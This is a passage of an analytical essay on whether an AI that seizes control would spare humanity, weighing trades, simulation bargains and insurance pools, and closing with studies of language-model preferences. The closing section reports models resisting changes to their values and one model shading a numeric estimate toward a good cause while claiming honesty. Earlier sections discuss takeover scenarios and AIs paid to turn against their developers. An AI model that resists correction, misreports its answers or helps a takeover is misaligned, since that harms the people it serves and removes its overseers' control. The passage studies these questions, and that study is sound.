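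Some claims on the budget overlap. If the AI keeps Earth habitable for humans, it also spares whales and crows, and the same year's delay covers both. But Greenblatt points out that an AI with very little motivation to save people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping the humans in a shelter. In that case, saving the whales would take a separate share of the budget.

A kind AI might not set aside any resources to give away. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills, gains 1,000 points from each star it uses for itself, and gains only ten from each star it gives to humans. This AI would never give humans a star. But killing eight billion people would be as bad, by its standards, as losing eight million stars, so the reader thought it would accept a small delay to keep people alive.

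The delay would have to be very short. Ord estimates that waiting a year loses about three galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, a delay of about a quarter of an hour loses eight million stars. The AI would have to care nearly 40,000 times as much about each life to wait a year. Still, this AI has no fixed budget that other claimants could use up. It weighs each life against what it would lose by saving it, so the arrival of another species in need doesn't change the result for humans.

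### Trades that pay for themselves

An AI with linear returns should accept any offer worth more to it than what it gives up. Suppose humanity's friends offer it 30 parts per billion of its resources to spare Earth, and sparing Earth means giving up 10. It gains 20. If someone else offers it 5 for a favor in a distant galaxy that means giving up 2, it can accept both offers and gain another 3. The amount it gives up for the wishes of others depends on how many good offers it gets, and a thousand more bidders with compatible wishes would leave humanity's trade as attractive as before.

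Other trades could slightly increase what the AI loses by sparing Earth. If it can sell the use of its galaxies at a 50% profit, each galaxy lost through delay is worth one and a half galaxies to it, and the year's delay amounts to a loss of 15 parts per billion. An offer of 30 parts per billion is still enough to make up for that.

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, one commenter likewise argued that a profitable trade with humanity's friends should hardly compete with the AI's other business. The commenter listed some exceptions. The AI might have a better deal that it had to start at once, or one that tied up all its resources without making up for the profits it missed elsewhere. Finding humanity's friends might take more effort than the trade was worth, and each trade might make later ones harder to arrange. The AI might also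 strongly dislike what the friends wanted it to do.

The exception about timing matters most for people on Earth. The AI can put off most favors in distant galaxies, but it has to decide what to do with Earth while Earth is still nearly all it has. Anyone who wanted something from its first factories would compete directly with the people living where it would build them.

Another commenter distinguished two kinds of request. An example of the first involves an AI that tortures simulated humans because it learns something from the simulations. It could remove the suffering by changing the simulations slightly and still learn nearly as much, so it should agree to do this in exchange for a planet. The second kind is for something everybody wants equally, which the commenter called a Thneed, after the garment that everyone needs in a Dr. Seuss story. If Anna gives Boris her Thneed, she loses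 exactly as much as he gains, and the effort of arranging the exchange makes it a net loss. The commenter thought that leaving humans the solar system was the second kind of request, because "Everybody wants to eat Earth."

Matolcsi replied that he wanted to keep Earth much more than most AIs wanted to consume it. That answers the commenter if the AI wants Earth only for its matter, but it may not be enough if another bidder wants Earth for a particular purpose.

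### Rival uses of Earth

Earth cannot be both a habitable planet and a factory for probes. When two bidders want incompatible things done with it, the AI should accept the offer that leaves it with the larger gain, even if the other offer is larger.

| Bidder's wish | Offer | What the AI gives up | The AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Earth | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Use Earth or its people in some other way | 25 | 1 | 24 |

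*Invented figures, in parts per billion of the reachable universe.*

The rival wins even though humanity's friends offer more. The AI gives up 9 more to do what the friends ask than to do what the rival asks, so the friends have to offer more than 34 to win. If the rival is willing to go up to 100, they have to offer more than 109. The AI still gives up only 10 by sparing Earth, but it can demand far more because someone else wants the planet, so strong competition can hurt humanity's friends even when they win.

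The result depends on the delay. At Ord's rate, the AI would give up only 0.2 by sparing Earth, so the friends' original offer would leave it with a gain of 29.8, and they would win. An AI that was going to wait a year anyway would also give up almost nothing by sparing Earth.

It is unclear who would make the rival offer. Greenblatt suggested aliens who would pay a huge fraction of their resources to perform rituals on the civilization that built the AI, but he doubted they would outbid everyone else. In his later notes, he found it unclear why anyone would care about killing a powerless group of humans or doing something as bad to them. One possible reason he gave was that someone might use harm to humans as a threat and pay the AI to carry it out, which would probably lead to fates worse than death.

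Humanity's friends can outbid ordinary buyers because they are so attached to the people on Earth, but that attachment would also make them the best targets for this kind of extortion. Greenblatt thinks motives to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them, add perhaps an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. These figures cover motives that AIs acquire in training as well as any that others pay for.

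Humanity's friends could even weaken their own offer for Earth by also offering to reward an AI for keeping copies of people. Matolcsi would give an AI a fifth as much for running conscious copies of people as for leaving them alone on Earth. Suppose the friends keep this ratio and offer 30 parts per billion for Earth and 6 for copies, and sparing Earth takes 10 parts per billion of the AI's resources. Keeping only copies would take a negligible amount, about a trillionth by Greenblatt's estimate. The AI gains 20 by sparing Earth and almost 6 by making copies, so it spares Earth. But if the friends offer 12 for Earth and 2.4 for copies, it gains only 2 by sparing Earth and almost 2.4 by making copies, so it will scan everyone and build its factory. The friends have to offer at least 12.5 for Earth, rather than 10, because they also reward copies.

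The friends could avoid this by offering nothing for copies, but then an AI that was unwilling to spare Earth would have less reason to save anyone. A shelter might be a better compromise. If the friends mainly wanted people to stay physically alive, they could let the AI use most of the planet, and they would no longer compete with bidders who wanted to use it as a factory.

### Buyers who can share

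Two bidders who want the same people may not have to compete either. Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others, as with a recording. Greenblatt pointed out that an AI could copy uploaded minds for free, so it could sell them to one buyer and still sell them to another. He thought most of the burden would come from saving people in the first place. Running their uploads reasonably afterward might take far less than 10⁻²⁵ of the universe. At Matolcsi's rate, the AI would lose 10⁻²⁵ of the universe by delaying for a third of a nanosecond.

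So the aliens could get uploaded copies of everyone for their rituals, while humanity's friends could still pay for the originals to live on Earth. The AI would be willing to deal with both. But Greenblatt added that people might not want their uploads used in bizarre alien rituals, and the friends might not want to pay for a rescue that allowed this.

If either side insisted on being the only buyer, it would have to compensate the AI for the lost sales. Suppose ten groups of aliens each offer 3 parts per billion for a copy of humanity. The AI can sell ten copies for 30 and spare Earth as well. Humanity's friends can still have Earth spared for a little over 10, but if they also want the AI to sell no copies, they have to offer more than 40, or more than 3,010 if there are a thousand groups. Aliens who wanted to be the only ones with humans would likewise have to outbid the friends and all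 the other aliens combined.

That makes it less likely that one strange buyer would get everyone and leave the friends with nothing, but it also makes it harder for the friends to protect every copy. Another buyer could do whatever they wanted with a copy of someone's mind, and the original person, living safely on Earth, might never know the copy had been sold.

### AIs that anyone can sway

If parties friendly to humanity could easily sway an AI with simulations, other simulators would try to sway it too, and Greenblatt thought the AI might lose everything it had.

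The first bidder might gain far more than they give up. Suppose the AI will hand over a galaxy to whoever runs the most simulations of the AI, and one bidder uses the energy of one star to run enough to impress it. A second bidder can get the same galaxy by using two stars, and a third by using three. The bidding will continue until the winner uses resources worth nearly as much to them as the galaxy.

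One comment on Matolcsi's essay argued that humanity's friends could then trade with whoever had won the AI's resources. This would probably make Earth more expensive to save, but not impossibly so. If other bidders have already claimed the galaxies the AI will settle, they bear the loss when it starts a year late, so they will want it to turn Earth into a factory unless somebody compensates them. On Matolcsi's figure, their loss is at most 10 parts per billion, so the friends would have to pay about as much as they would pay an AI with linear returns, rather than the lower price they had hoped for.

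A similar danger may exist before any AI takes over. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) discusses AIs that pursue rewards, deployment or similar measures of success. Many of these AIs would take few resources to satisfy, so their developers might easily reward them for behaving well. But other misaligned AIs, or people trying to seize power, could also reward them for turning against their developers. The AIs might respond even to incentives from someone who had never broken into the company.

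The offer might come from an AI that does not exist yet. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from the same year, speculates that some fitness-seeking AIs would help with a takeover because they expected future AIs to win and then reward them for helping. This is close to Matolcsi's scheme with the roles reversed. An AI that responded to distant rewards might get both offers, but it could not both help with the takeover and help prevent it.

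### What people on Earth would be competing with

For people already living on Earth, the most important competing claim may be the AI's own need to win. The examples so far count only the galaxies the AI would lose by waiting, but one commenter argued that every extra year on Earth also left time for someone to build another hostile AI or for an asteroid to hit the planet. If waiting a year added even a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, the AI would expect to lose 1,000 parts per billion, a hundred times Matolcsi's upper estimate for the delay. An offer of 30 parts per billion from humanity's friends would then fail even if nobody else were bidding.

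Matolcsi did not see why even a violent takeover would require the AI to hunt down everyone in Argentina. Once the AI was secure, a little more delay should be much less dangerous. It could also protect itself from asteroids by putting copies of itself elsewhere in the solar system, without first using up Earth.

People would be in the most danger during the takeover, when killing them might help the AI win. If they survived it, their fate would depend on something more like an ordinary trade. An AI with linear returns and no particular interest in humans would compare what it was offered for sparing them with what it would lose by waiting. Other bidders would make little difference unless they wanted Earth, its people, or the AI's earliest factories for themselves.

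An AI that spared people out of kindness might not auction them. If it cared about what existing people wanted, it could refuse to sell them at any price. But if it had only set aside a small budget for them, it might sell them to someone who offered more than that budget, so slight kindness could be outbid just as a small bid from humanity's friends could.

### When the AI has enough

The AI might also have diminishing returns, meaning each extra galaxy is worth less to it than the last. This makes the AI easier to persuade to give up a few galaxies, but may also make it harder to compensate. If the AI adds up everything it owns across all branches, the galaxies it loses and gains fall in value together, so it should still give up 10 parts per billion to get 30, as long as it wants any more galaxies.

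An unaligned AI that already had everything it needed would lose nothing it cared about by sparing Earth, so even very slight kindness or dislike toward people could determine whether they survived. Nobody could change its mind by offering it more galaxies.

Before it reaches that point, bidders may start to compete even if they would not have competed over an AI with linear returns. Suppose the AI wants a reserve of 25 parts per billion in other branches in case it meets with disaster here, and has no use for more. Humanity's friends offer 30 for sparing Earth, which takes 10 from the AI. Another bidder offers 25 for a favor that takes 2. An AI with linear returns would accept both offers. This one accepts the second, which fills its reserve and takes less from it, and then has no reason to accept the first, even though the two bidders want different things. Soares mentioned this problem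 briefly when he told Greenblatt that humanity's chances depended partly on how the AI's goals "saturate."

An AI that does not know who is simulating it cannot rely on a single deal, because a promise from one simulator is useless if the AI is in another's simulation. An AI that mainly wants to survive should therefore try to satisfy every simulator whose wishes are compatible. If simulators friendly to humanity wanted Earth spared and others wanted small favors in distant galaxies, the AI should promise both.

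Humanity's friends would have a much harder time getting the AI to spare Earth if the other simulators wanted it destroyed. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that its world is real, a 20% chance that humanity's friends are simulating it, and a 70% chance that the others are. If its world is real, it will survive whatever it does. In a simulation, it will survive only if it does what the simulators want. Its chance of surviving is therefore 30% if it spares Earth and 80% if it destroys Earth.

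An AI that only wants to survive cannot do better than surviving, so Earth's friends could not make up for being outnumbered by offering it more planets, as they could with a paperclip maximizer. However much they loved Earth and however many planets they would give up for it, they would have to run more simulations than everyone who wanted it destroyed.

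## How much those who would pay for humanity could offer

An offer of 30 parts per billion is useless if those making it don't have the resources to cover it. Humans who kept control of their AI may own billions of galaxies, but they may also have an enormous number of lost worlds to save. How much they can offer for each one depends on the measure of the surviving branches relative to the lost ones. Nate Soares thinks the amount may be almost nothing, while David Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt think it is probably enough.

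### When all their matter would not buy a star

Suppose humanity survives only if 75 quantum events, each with a 50% chance, all turn out in its favor. The branches where it survives then have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure of those where it doesn't, or one part in 4 × 10²². A paperclip maximizer that adds up its results across all branches will discount whatever the survivors give it by the same factor. Ord's 20 billion galaxies contain about 2 × 10²¹ stars, if each has 100 billion. So if the survivors turned their whole universe into paperclips, the AI would value this about as much as a twentieth of a star in its own branch.

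Soares presented this as a rough calculation in a comment. On these figures, the survivors can no longer buy a star after about 71 tosses, not 75. The exact number hardly matters, because the AI would lose far more than one star from even a month's delay.

| What the AI would lose | Smallest measure survivors could have, relative to the lost, if they spent everything | The same, if they spent one part in ten million |
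|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 in 2 × 10²¹ (71 tosses) | 1 in 200 trillion |
| A month's delay, Ord's rate | 1 in 60 billion (36 tosses) | 1 in 6,000 |
| A year's delay, Ord's rate | 1 in 5 billion (32 tosses) | 1 in 500 |
| A year's delay, Matolcsi's upper estimate | 1 in 100 million (27 tosses) | 1 in 10 |

Matolcsi thinks people would easily agree to give one part in ten million of their resources. Under his upper estimate for delay, that is enough only if the branches where humanity keeps control have at least a tenth of the measure of those where it loses control. If humanity keeps control in 10% of branches, the ratio is one to nine and the offer is barely enough. If it keeps control in only 1%, the survivors have to give about ten times as much.

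The people willing to give up resources for humanity might still have enough. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi imagined dividing the reachable universe equally among everyone now alive. Eighty people would then own one part in 100 million. If humanity kept control in half of all branches, those 80 could secure a year's delay in the other half by giving up their entire shares. If humanity kept control in only 1% of branches, it would take about 8,000 people, and at one branch in a million, 80 million. At one in a billion, it would take 80 billion people, ten times as many as are now alive.

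One commenter at first thought that humans who won a tenth of the branches could save at most a tenth of the other Earths, but withdrew this after Matolcsi pointed out that an Earth is worth much more to humans than to most AIs. Another stressed that the benefit of such trades depends on how much success humans have. Trading lets the survivors spread their resources over more branches but doesn't increase the total, so it is no substitute for keeping control of AI.

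### Close relatives and distant ones

The survivors in other quantum branches who are most likely to care about the people on Earth are those whose history separated from ours most recently. They would include the same people, with the same friends and memories. But if humanity is going to lose, the outcome is probably settled some time before the end, so nearly all the branches that separate after that point are lost too. Soares gave the extreme example of someone who can already hear self-replicating factories approaching. No plausible amount of quantum luck will save that person, so almost no version of them will survive to offer the AI resources in exchange for sparing the others.

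Branches that separated from ours earlier have better odds of survival. Quantum events influence which children people conceive, so Soares thinks that a split 50 years ago would produce substantially different populations, some of which might handle AI much better. A split in the 1880s might replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science. But the survivors would be strangers, or at best relatives, and people can be very particular about who counts as themselves. Soares once watched a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourn that a different person would get to eat it.

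More distant survivors would also have more lost worlds to help. Soares therefore thinks humanity's potential helpers either are mostly dead or have too many others to save. Matolcsi objected that distant survivors are more numerous too, so only the ratio of surviving worlds to lost ones matters.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10¹⁵ of the branches that separated from ours five years ago survives, and its people are so attached to the dead that they spend a hundredth of everything they own on rescue. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the branches that separated 50 years ago survives, but its people spend only one part in ten million. Survivors in the five-year branches can then offer each lost world 10⁻¹⁷ of a universe, which covers about a second and a half of delay at Ord's rate. Survivors in the 50-year branches can offer 10⁻¹⁰, which covers six months. This is ten million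 times more, even though they spend a share of their resources that is a hundred thousand times smaller.

So the trade-off is less severe than it first looks, as long as the distant survivors want to save people like us at all. Greenblatt thinks many would. Anyone over 50 was alive 35 years ago, so they have counterparts in branches that separated then. He guesses that these people would value their counterparts, and their counterparts' children, more than a tenth as much as if the branches had never diverged. Matolcsi sees no reason to start counting from today rather than from 200 years ago, because he needs only a human civilization similar enough to ours that some of its members would have had the same idea.

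If the rescuers are that distant, promises people make today may have little to do with whether they pay. Matolcsi thinks a decision by us to pay if we survive is evidence that others will pay for us, so in a sense our decision would help save us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and claims part of the credit because he would have done the same if he were bigger. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a civilization that separated from ours long ago, but not for genetic copies of people now alive, whose decisions should be fairly strongly linked to ours.

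### Whether the odds could really be that low

Matolcsi and Greenblatt found it odd for someone who works on AI safety to believe that survival would take 75 lucky coin tosses. A person's existence depends on quantum events around the time of conception. If all the quantum luck of the last 50 years could change the chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, nobody born in that period could change it by more through a lifetime's work. Matolcsi suggested that such a person should buy mosquito nets instead of working on AI safety.

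Greenblatt illustrated the argument with numbers, supposing that Soares was 35 and that his existence had made an AI takeover less likely by one in ten billion. A little quantum randomness 35 years ago could have produced somebody else just as useful. Luck could therefore have lowered the risk by at least one in ten billion, which is about four trillion times 2⁻⁷⁵. The argument also works over shorter periods. Ten lucky tosses a decade ago might have changed the weather, kept Soares from catching a cold and given him an extra week of work. If his career lasts 20 years, that week lowers the risk by about one in ten trillion.

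Matolcsi also doubted that history was so predictable. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development while El Salvador's president legalized experiments on designer babies, and the experiments might work. He thought there were too many odd routes to success like this one to be nearly certain that all of them would fail.

Soares replied that he had used 2⁻⁷⁵ as a landmark between people who are obviously beyond help and people whose history separated from ours long ago, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. It was the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star. He thought 75 tosses starting 50 years ago would very likely be enough to save the world. If Earth really was doomed, his best guess was that 75 tosses starting today would not be enough, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

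He also distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that could lead someone to give humanity a 50% chance of survival. They might think humanity survives in half the branches. Or they might not know how hard it is to align an AI, and so whether nearly every branch succeeds or nearly every branch fails. In both cases they could reasonably work to improve humanity's chances. But in the second case, if alignment turns out to be hard, there are almost no survivors anywhere to pay for the rest.

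This distinction seems to be the best part of Soares's case, and Greenblatt's calculation does not fully answer it. Greenblatt admitted that he averaged over cases where Soares's work would be very useful and cases where it would be useless, but the trade depends on what happens in the doomed cases. Even if the calculation is right, it rules out much less than it seems to. Greenblatt acknowledged that it would be "rough" for the trade if only one branch in ten billion survived. By Ord's figures, the survivors could then pay for six months of delay if they gave up everything they owned. On Matolcsi's upper estimate, they could pay for less than four days.

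### Paying for the right worlds

Soares had also argued that the survivors would struggle to identify which AIs to pay, an objection he later gave up. He compared their task to inferring the position of every particle in a gas from its temperature and pressure. It's easy to describe a plausible arrangement, but very hard to pick out the ones that could have come from gas squeezed into one corner of the box 13 billion years ago. He argued that the survivors would likewise imagine a vast number of plausible civilizations that had never existed, and waste most of their resources on them.

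If the survivors' best guess still left them 50 coin tosses short of knowing which worlds were real, only about one part in 10¹⁵ of what they offered would go to a real one. If only one branch in a billion survived, that would add the equivalent of about 30 tosses. They would then be 80 tosses short and unable to offer enough to get a star in exchange. Soares thought they might easily be a thousand tosses short.

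A commenter raised a similar problem about the variety of AIs. If it takes 100 yes-or-no answers to specify what an AI wants, there are about 10³⁰ possible kinds of AI. Giving ten planets to each kind would take 10³¹ planets, far more than the reachable universe contains.

Matolcsi replied that no branch has to pay every kind of AI. Each group of survivors can use a quantum event to pick one kind at random, so that different branches pay different kinds. If a kind wins in one lost branch out of 10³⁰, it will get paid in about one surviving branch out of 10³⁰, and the trade is as good for it as if there were only one kind.

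He also thought that wrong guesses would not matter, because an AI would be just as ignorant. Suppose that humans succeed in half of all branches and run two simulated takeovers in each of those. That makes two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI should think it two-thirds likely that it is in a simulation. It might then learn how strong gravity is on its planet, how many eyes its makers have, and the name of the head of the company. The simulators might have chosen some of these details badly, but if the AI can't tell which are realistic, each detail is equally surprising whether its world is real or simulated, and it should still think a simulation two-thirds likely.

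Another commenter answered that an ideal reasoner would prefer the simpler explanation, which is that the AI is real. Describing a real AI only requires describing physics and the AI's location, while describing a simulated one also requires saying which of countless possible simulations it is in. Matolcsi thought the two descriptions would be about equally long, and that the survivors could use real planets instead of simulations if necessary.

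Neither could persuade the other, so Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide, and Soares accepted. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares withdrew the objection. He accepted that simulators could use a real species in their own territory as a sample, and he conceded that bad guesses would not ruin the trade. If AIs cannot tell real worlds from invented ones, and the AIs in the two kinds of world don't differ in their values in any way they could predict, then AIs that accept the offer end up controlling more in total than AIs that refuse it, so each should accept.

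The concession seems right, and it removes what could have been by far the largest discount on the value of the survivors' resources. An AI that could tell real worlds from plausible fakes would still refuse, and Soares still thought it would be quite hard to fool a superintelligence about this. He also still saw the whole scheme as a sale to nearby aliens, and nothing he conceded increases the number of survivors.

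### Money from other species

If too few humans survive, other evolved species might pay instead. Greenblatt assumed, conservatively in his view, that evolved species, as opposed to unaligned AIs, end up with 1% of all resources, weighted by measure. He also assumed that they spend a millionth of this share on saving strangers from AIs. That comes to one part in 100 million of all resources, which he thought would buy a lot.

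That equals Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, so the aliens' offer would be just enough on that figure and 50 times what is needed at Ord's rate. Elsewhere under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt guessed that evolved life controls about half of all resources, which would raise the offer to one part in a million for each lost world. He also thought the trade would take a fairly small share of resources if evolved life controlled only a thousandth. At the same rate of giving, the offer would then be one part in a billion, enough for five years' delay at Ord's rate but only about five weeks at Matolcsi's.

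Soares didn't mind the assumption that evolved life wins 1% of the time, provided that most of it isn't human. He doubted that humans win nearly that often, even counting every branch since about 12,000 years ago. He objected mainly to the millionth, because he expected successful species to spend their resources on creatures more like themselves, who had separated from them much more recently. He saw no decision-theoretic reason for them to rescue especially foolish aliens. They might do it out of kindness, but then humanity would be relying on how much kindness there is in the universe, which he was unsure about.

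All of this depends far more on how often civilizations keep control of their AIs than on how many aliens there are. If intelligent life were ten times as common, there would be ten times as many successful civilizations, but also ten times as many failed ones for them to save. Observations of the sky haven't shown how often civilizations keep control.

The number of aliens affects how much humanity's friends must offer, since Matolcsi's upper estimate for delay assumes that the nearest expanding civilization could be as close as 100 million light-years. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the economist Robin Hanson describes a universe that starts out empty. Some civilizations then expand for a few billion years before they meet.

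If the aliens in Hanson's sketch expand at close to the speed of light, their borders would be billions of light-years from where they started. Ignoring the expansion of space, an AI that could reach three billion light-years before it met anyone would lose about one part in a billion of its resources by waiting a year. That is a tenth of Matolcsi's upper estimate and a tenth of what Greenblatt's aliens could pay. Hanson's sketch is a theory about aliens nobody has seen, so it is little more than a reason to think the price could be lower.

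### An insurance pool

Soares asked why aliens would save strangers. Greenblatt suggested they might do it to protect themselves. Before a species builds advanced AI, it doesn't know whether it will keep control, so it might want to join an insurance pool.

His example has three inhabited planets with equal measure. On each, the inhabitants think there is a 50% chance that an AI will take over, and the risks are independent. They would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid being killed. All three planets agree that whoever keeps control will pay the AIs on the other planets to spare the people there. The agreement does not cover anyone who would have refused to pay after keeping control.

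Without the pool, each species has a 50% chance of dying. With it, they die only if all three lose control, a chance of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. One winner would have more than enough to save the other two. If it split a thousandth of its universe between their AIs, each AI would get one part in 2,000, which is 50,000 times Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay.

The pool helps much less if the planets tend to fail together. If alignment is either easy for everyone or impossible for everyone, all three survive or all three die, and the risk stays at 50%. In an intermediate case, there might be an even chance that one toss decides the fate of all three planets or that each gets its own toss.

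| Planets in the pool | Risk of death if failures are independent | If there is an even chance that all share one fate | If all certainly share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 31% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 25% | 50% |

*The three-planet case with independent risks is Greenblatt's. The other figures extend it.*

Adding planets removes the independent part of the risk but not the shared part. In the middle column, the risk stays at 25% or higher however large the pool is.

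Soares thinks that much of the risk is shared. In many of the worlds where he expects humanity to die, a far more competent civilization could have aligned its AI, but Earth was nowhere close. He thinks that pooling with other species that look equally doomed would help Earth little more than relying on its own branches.

Greenblatt agreed that failures were probably linked, but not so tightly that every civilization in a large pool would fail. He asked Soares to consider all civilizations that seemed about as competent as ours. Even in the worst tenth of cases, where alignment turns out to be very hard, he expected more than 0.1% of them to keep control. If each of these gave up a thousandth of its resources, together they could offer each lost world about one part in a million, a hundred times Matolcsi's upper estimate. Greenblatt himself was much more hopeful, putting the risk of takeover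 at 35% and expecting about 30% of similar civilizations to avoid one even in the worst tenth of cases.

The disagreement about how many would survive in the worst cases is hard to settle, because both sides are guessing how unobserved civilizations would fare at something nobody has yet done. But the pool needs very few survivors. At Matolcsi's rate, it could pay for a year's delay if one civilization in 100,000 survived, and at Ord's rate if one in five million did.

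### Why anyone would insure a bad risk

Even if some members had enough resources to contribute, they might not want humanity in the pool. Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumor who asks healthy people to share the risk of cancer with him. He might argue that before they looked around, any of them could have been the one with the tumor. They would answer that they don't smoke. They might still give him money, but as charity. Likewise, a competent civilization that thinks a little harder will realize that it is at low risk and has no reason to insure a reckless one.

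Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at the age of ten. He imagined a selfish society in which every child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. Each child promises to give up a millionth of the galaxy if they get it, in return for excellent health care if they don't. Nearly everyone would be better off with this agreement, and those who get a galaxy would regret it only after finding out. If they follow updateless decision theory, they will keep their promise even then.

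Soares does expect some successful civilizations to look back at the moments when their own history could have gone wrong, and to pay for the branches where it did. But they would choose the best insurance they could get, and he thinks helping foolish aliens would be far down the list. For example, a civilization might have a small group of rogues who could start an uprising and launch an unfinished AI. The civilization could work out what that particular AI would want and make it an offer directly. He suspects that bargains like this would use up the whole insurance budget.

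He also pointed out that the survivors could keep the resources they would have given to AIs and recreate the dead in their own simulations. Several other commenters asked Matolcsi why not simply do this. It would be enough for someone who wanted as many happy human lives as possible, but Matolcsi wants the people on a real Earth to keep living there, which requires a trade with the AI that controls it.

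Soares also objected that humanity's offer asks others to decide whether to join without considering how competent they are. He compared it to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. An agent might agree to ignore some distant digit of pi if offered enough, since it can think well without knowing that digit. But ignoring its own competence would interfere with almost everything it thinks about, and it should be suspicious of anyone who asks it to.

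Greenblatt denied that anyone was trying to cheat more competent species. As he understood Soares's odds, humanity still had about a 15% chance of keeping control, and in that case humans would be the ones paying. They would not need to settle the details now, as long as they made good choices later.

James Faville, who joined the discussion later, argued that Soares had considered the wrong party, because humans today cannot trade with distant aliens but the AI they would build if they succeeded at alignment could. That AI could know every physical fact about human history up to the present. It would only have to ignore some of the logical facts that determine whether a civilization with that history can align an AI, and it could reason perfectly well without them.

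On Faville's view, other AIs would also be willing to trade with an AI that turned out never to exist, if its existence had seemed likely enough beforehand. They would then discount humanity's offer by something like the 15% chance of success, rather than by 2⁻⁷⁵. This would solve the problem of the doomed worlds with no survivors, but the trading partners would have to give up real resources now because of what someone might have done for them if the laws of logic had turned out differently, and that is a lot to expect.

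Faville guessed there was about a 30% chance that some insurance trade would let humanity survive to a substantial extent if it lost control and nothing that took fewer resources saved it. Greenblatt came to agree with Soares that kindness was more likely than insurance to save people. He guessed that if kindness did not provide enough, insurance was 35% likely to make a difference on his own view of the risks and 20% likely on Soares's.

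## What training on human data does to a model's attitude to humans

Researchers can partly test Matolcsi's worry that training on human data would give an AI strong preferences about humans. No one has observed an AI that controls a planet, but researchers can experiment on language models. They often fine-tune a model, which means briefly training it further on a narrow set of examples, and then look for changes in how it behaves on other tasks.

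A model might be indifferent to people, care about what they want, or want something specific from them, such as power over them. Few of the experiments were designed to distinguish these attitudes. For example, a model that gives someone dangerous medical advice could be indifferent to the person's health or could want to hurt them.

### How models value human lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 18 open-source and five proprietary models pairs of possible states of the world, drawn from 500 short descriptions, and asked them to choose "A" or "B." The researchers used the answers to give each outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes that were more likely to be chosen. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better. A model that prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z, and the largest models broke this rule less than 1% of the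 time.

The researchers then worked out how many lives in one group a model treated as equal to a life in another. For each group they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where U is the score for N people, and a and b are numbers that make the curve match the model's choices. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

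Ratios like these can make a modest preference look extreme. If a is 1 for both groups and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in one group equal one in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a is 0.5 for both, the same difference in b gives a ratio of a hundred to one. So a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can seem to value some people at almost nothing, even if it only slightly favors one country's name over another's.

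GPT-4o may not have had any preference between countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with a five-point scale that included "No preference," and GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair of countries. This result doesn't explain why GPT-4o put its own wellbeing ahead of a human's. But even a model that counted an American life as a tenth of a Japanese one would care about Americans far more than Christiano's argument from slight kindness requires.

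*Utility Engineering* also found that larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although some capable models did not. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed. Some models were "anti-aligned" with specific individuals, which is closer to a hostile wish, but not one directed at humanity in general.

It is doubtful that models hold such preferences firmly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested seven versions of 100 of the outcomes, ranging from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. If a model liked what made an outcome good, a better version should never have won less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met this standard in only 41.3% of cases, or 58.6% when it reasoned before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and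 74.3%, so consistency did not simply increase with size. The test is strict, since one small drop in win rate anywhere across the seven versions counts as a failure.

A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five settings, such as writing a news article or a video script, and found that preferences shifted substantially between settings. An AI whose regard for people varied this much might spare them during one task but not another.

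### Whether preferences affect what models do

If a model really wanted to save certain lives, it might work harder when its work would save them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to rank outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or religions. They then had each model write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the model won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. For each task, they compared the model's work for an outcome it had ranked high with its work for one it had ranked low.

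Across 8,400 pairs, judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written after a direct plea for effort won 76.8% of the time. They did worse when the sponsor was going to fund something plainly harmful, winning 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached. Aversion to serious harm apparently affected the models' effort, but a preference between two groups of people did not.

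Models can also favor a good cause when nobody wants them to. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user wanted the most accurate estimate, but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one case, the money would go to the good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, insisting along the way that it was being honest.

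This is some evidence of care, since most of the models leaned somewhat toward the good cause. But it falls short of kindness in Christiano's sense, because the user wanted an accurate number. An AI that quietly overrode people to get good outcomes could be generous and still give them a future they would not have chosen.

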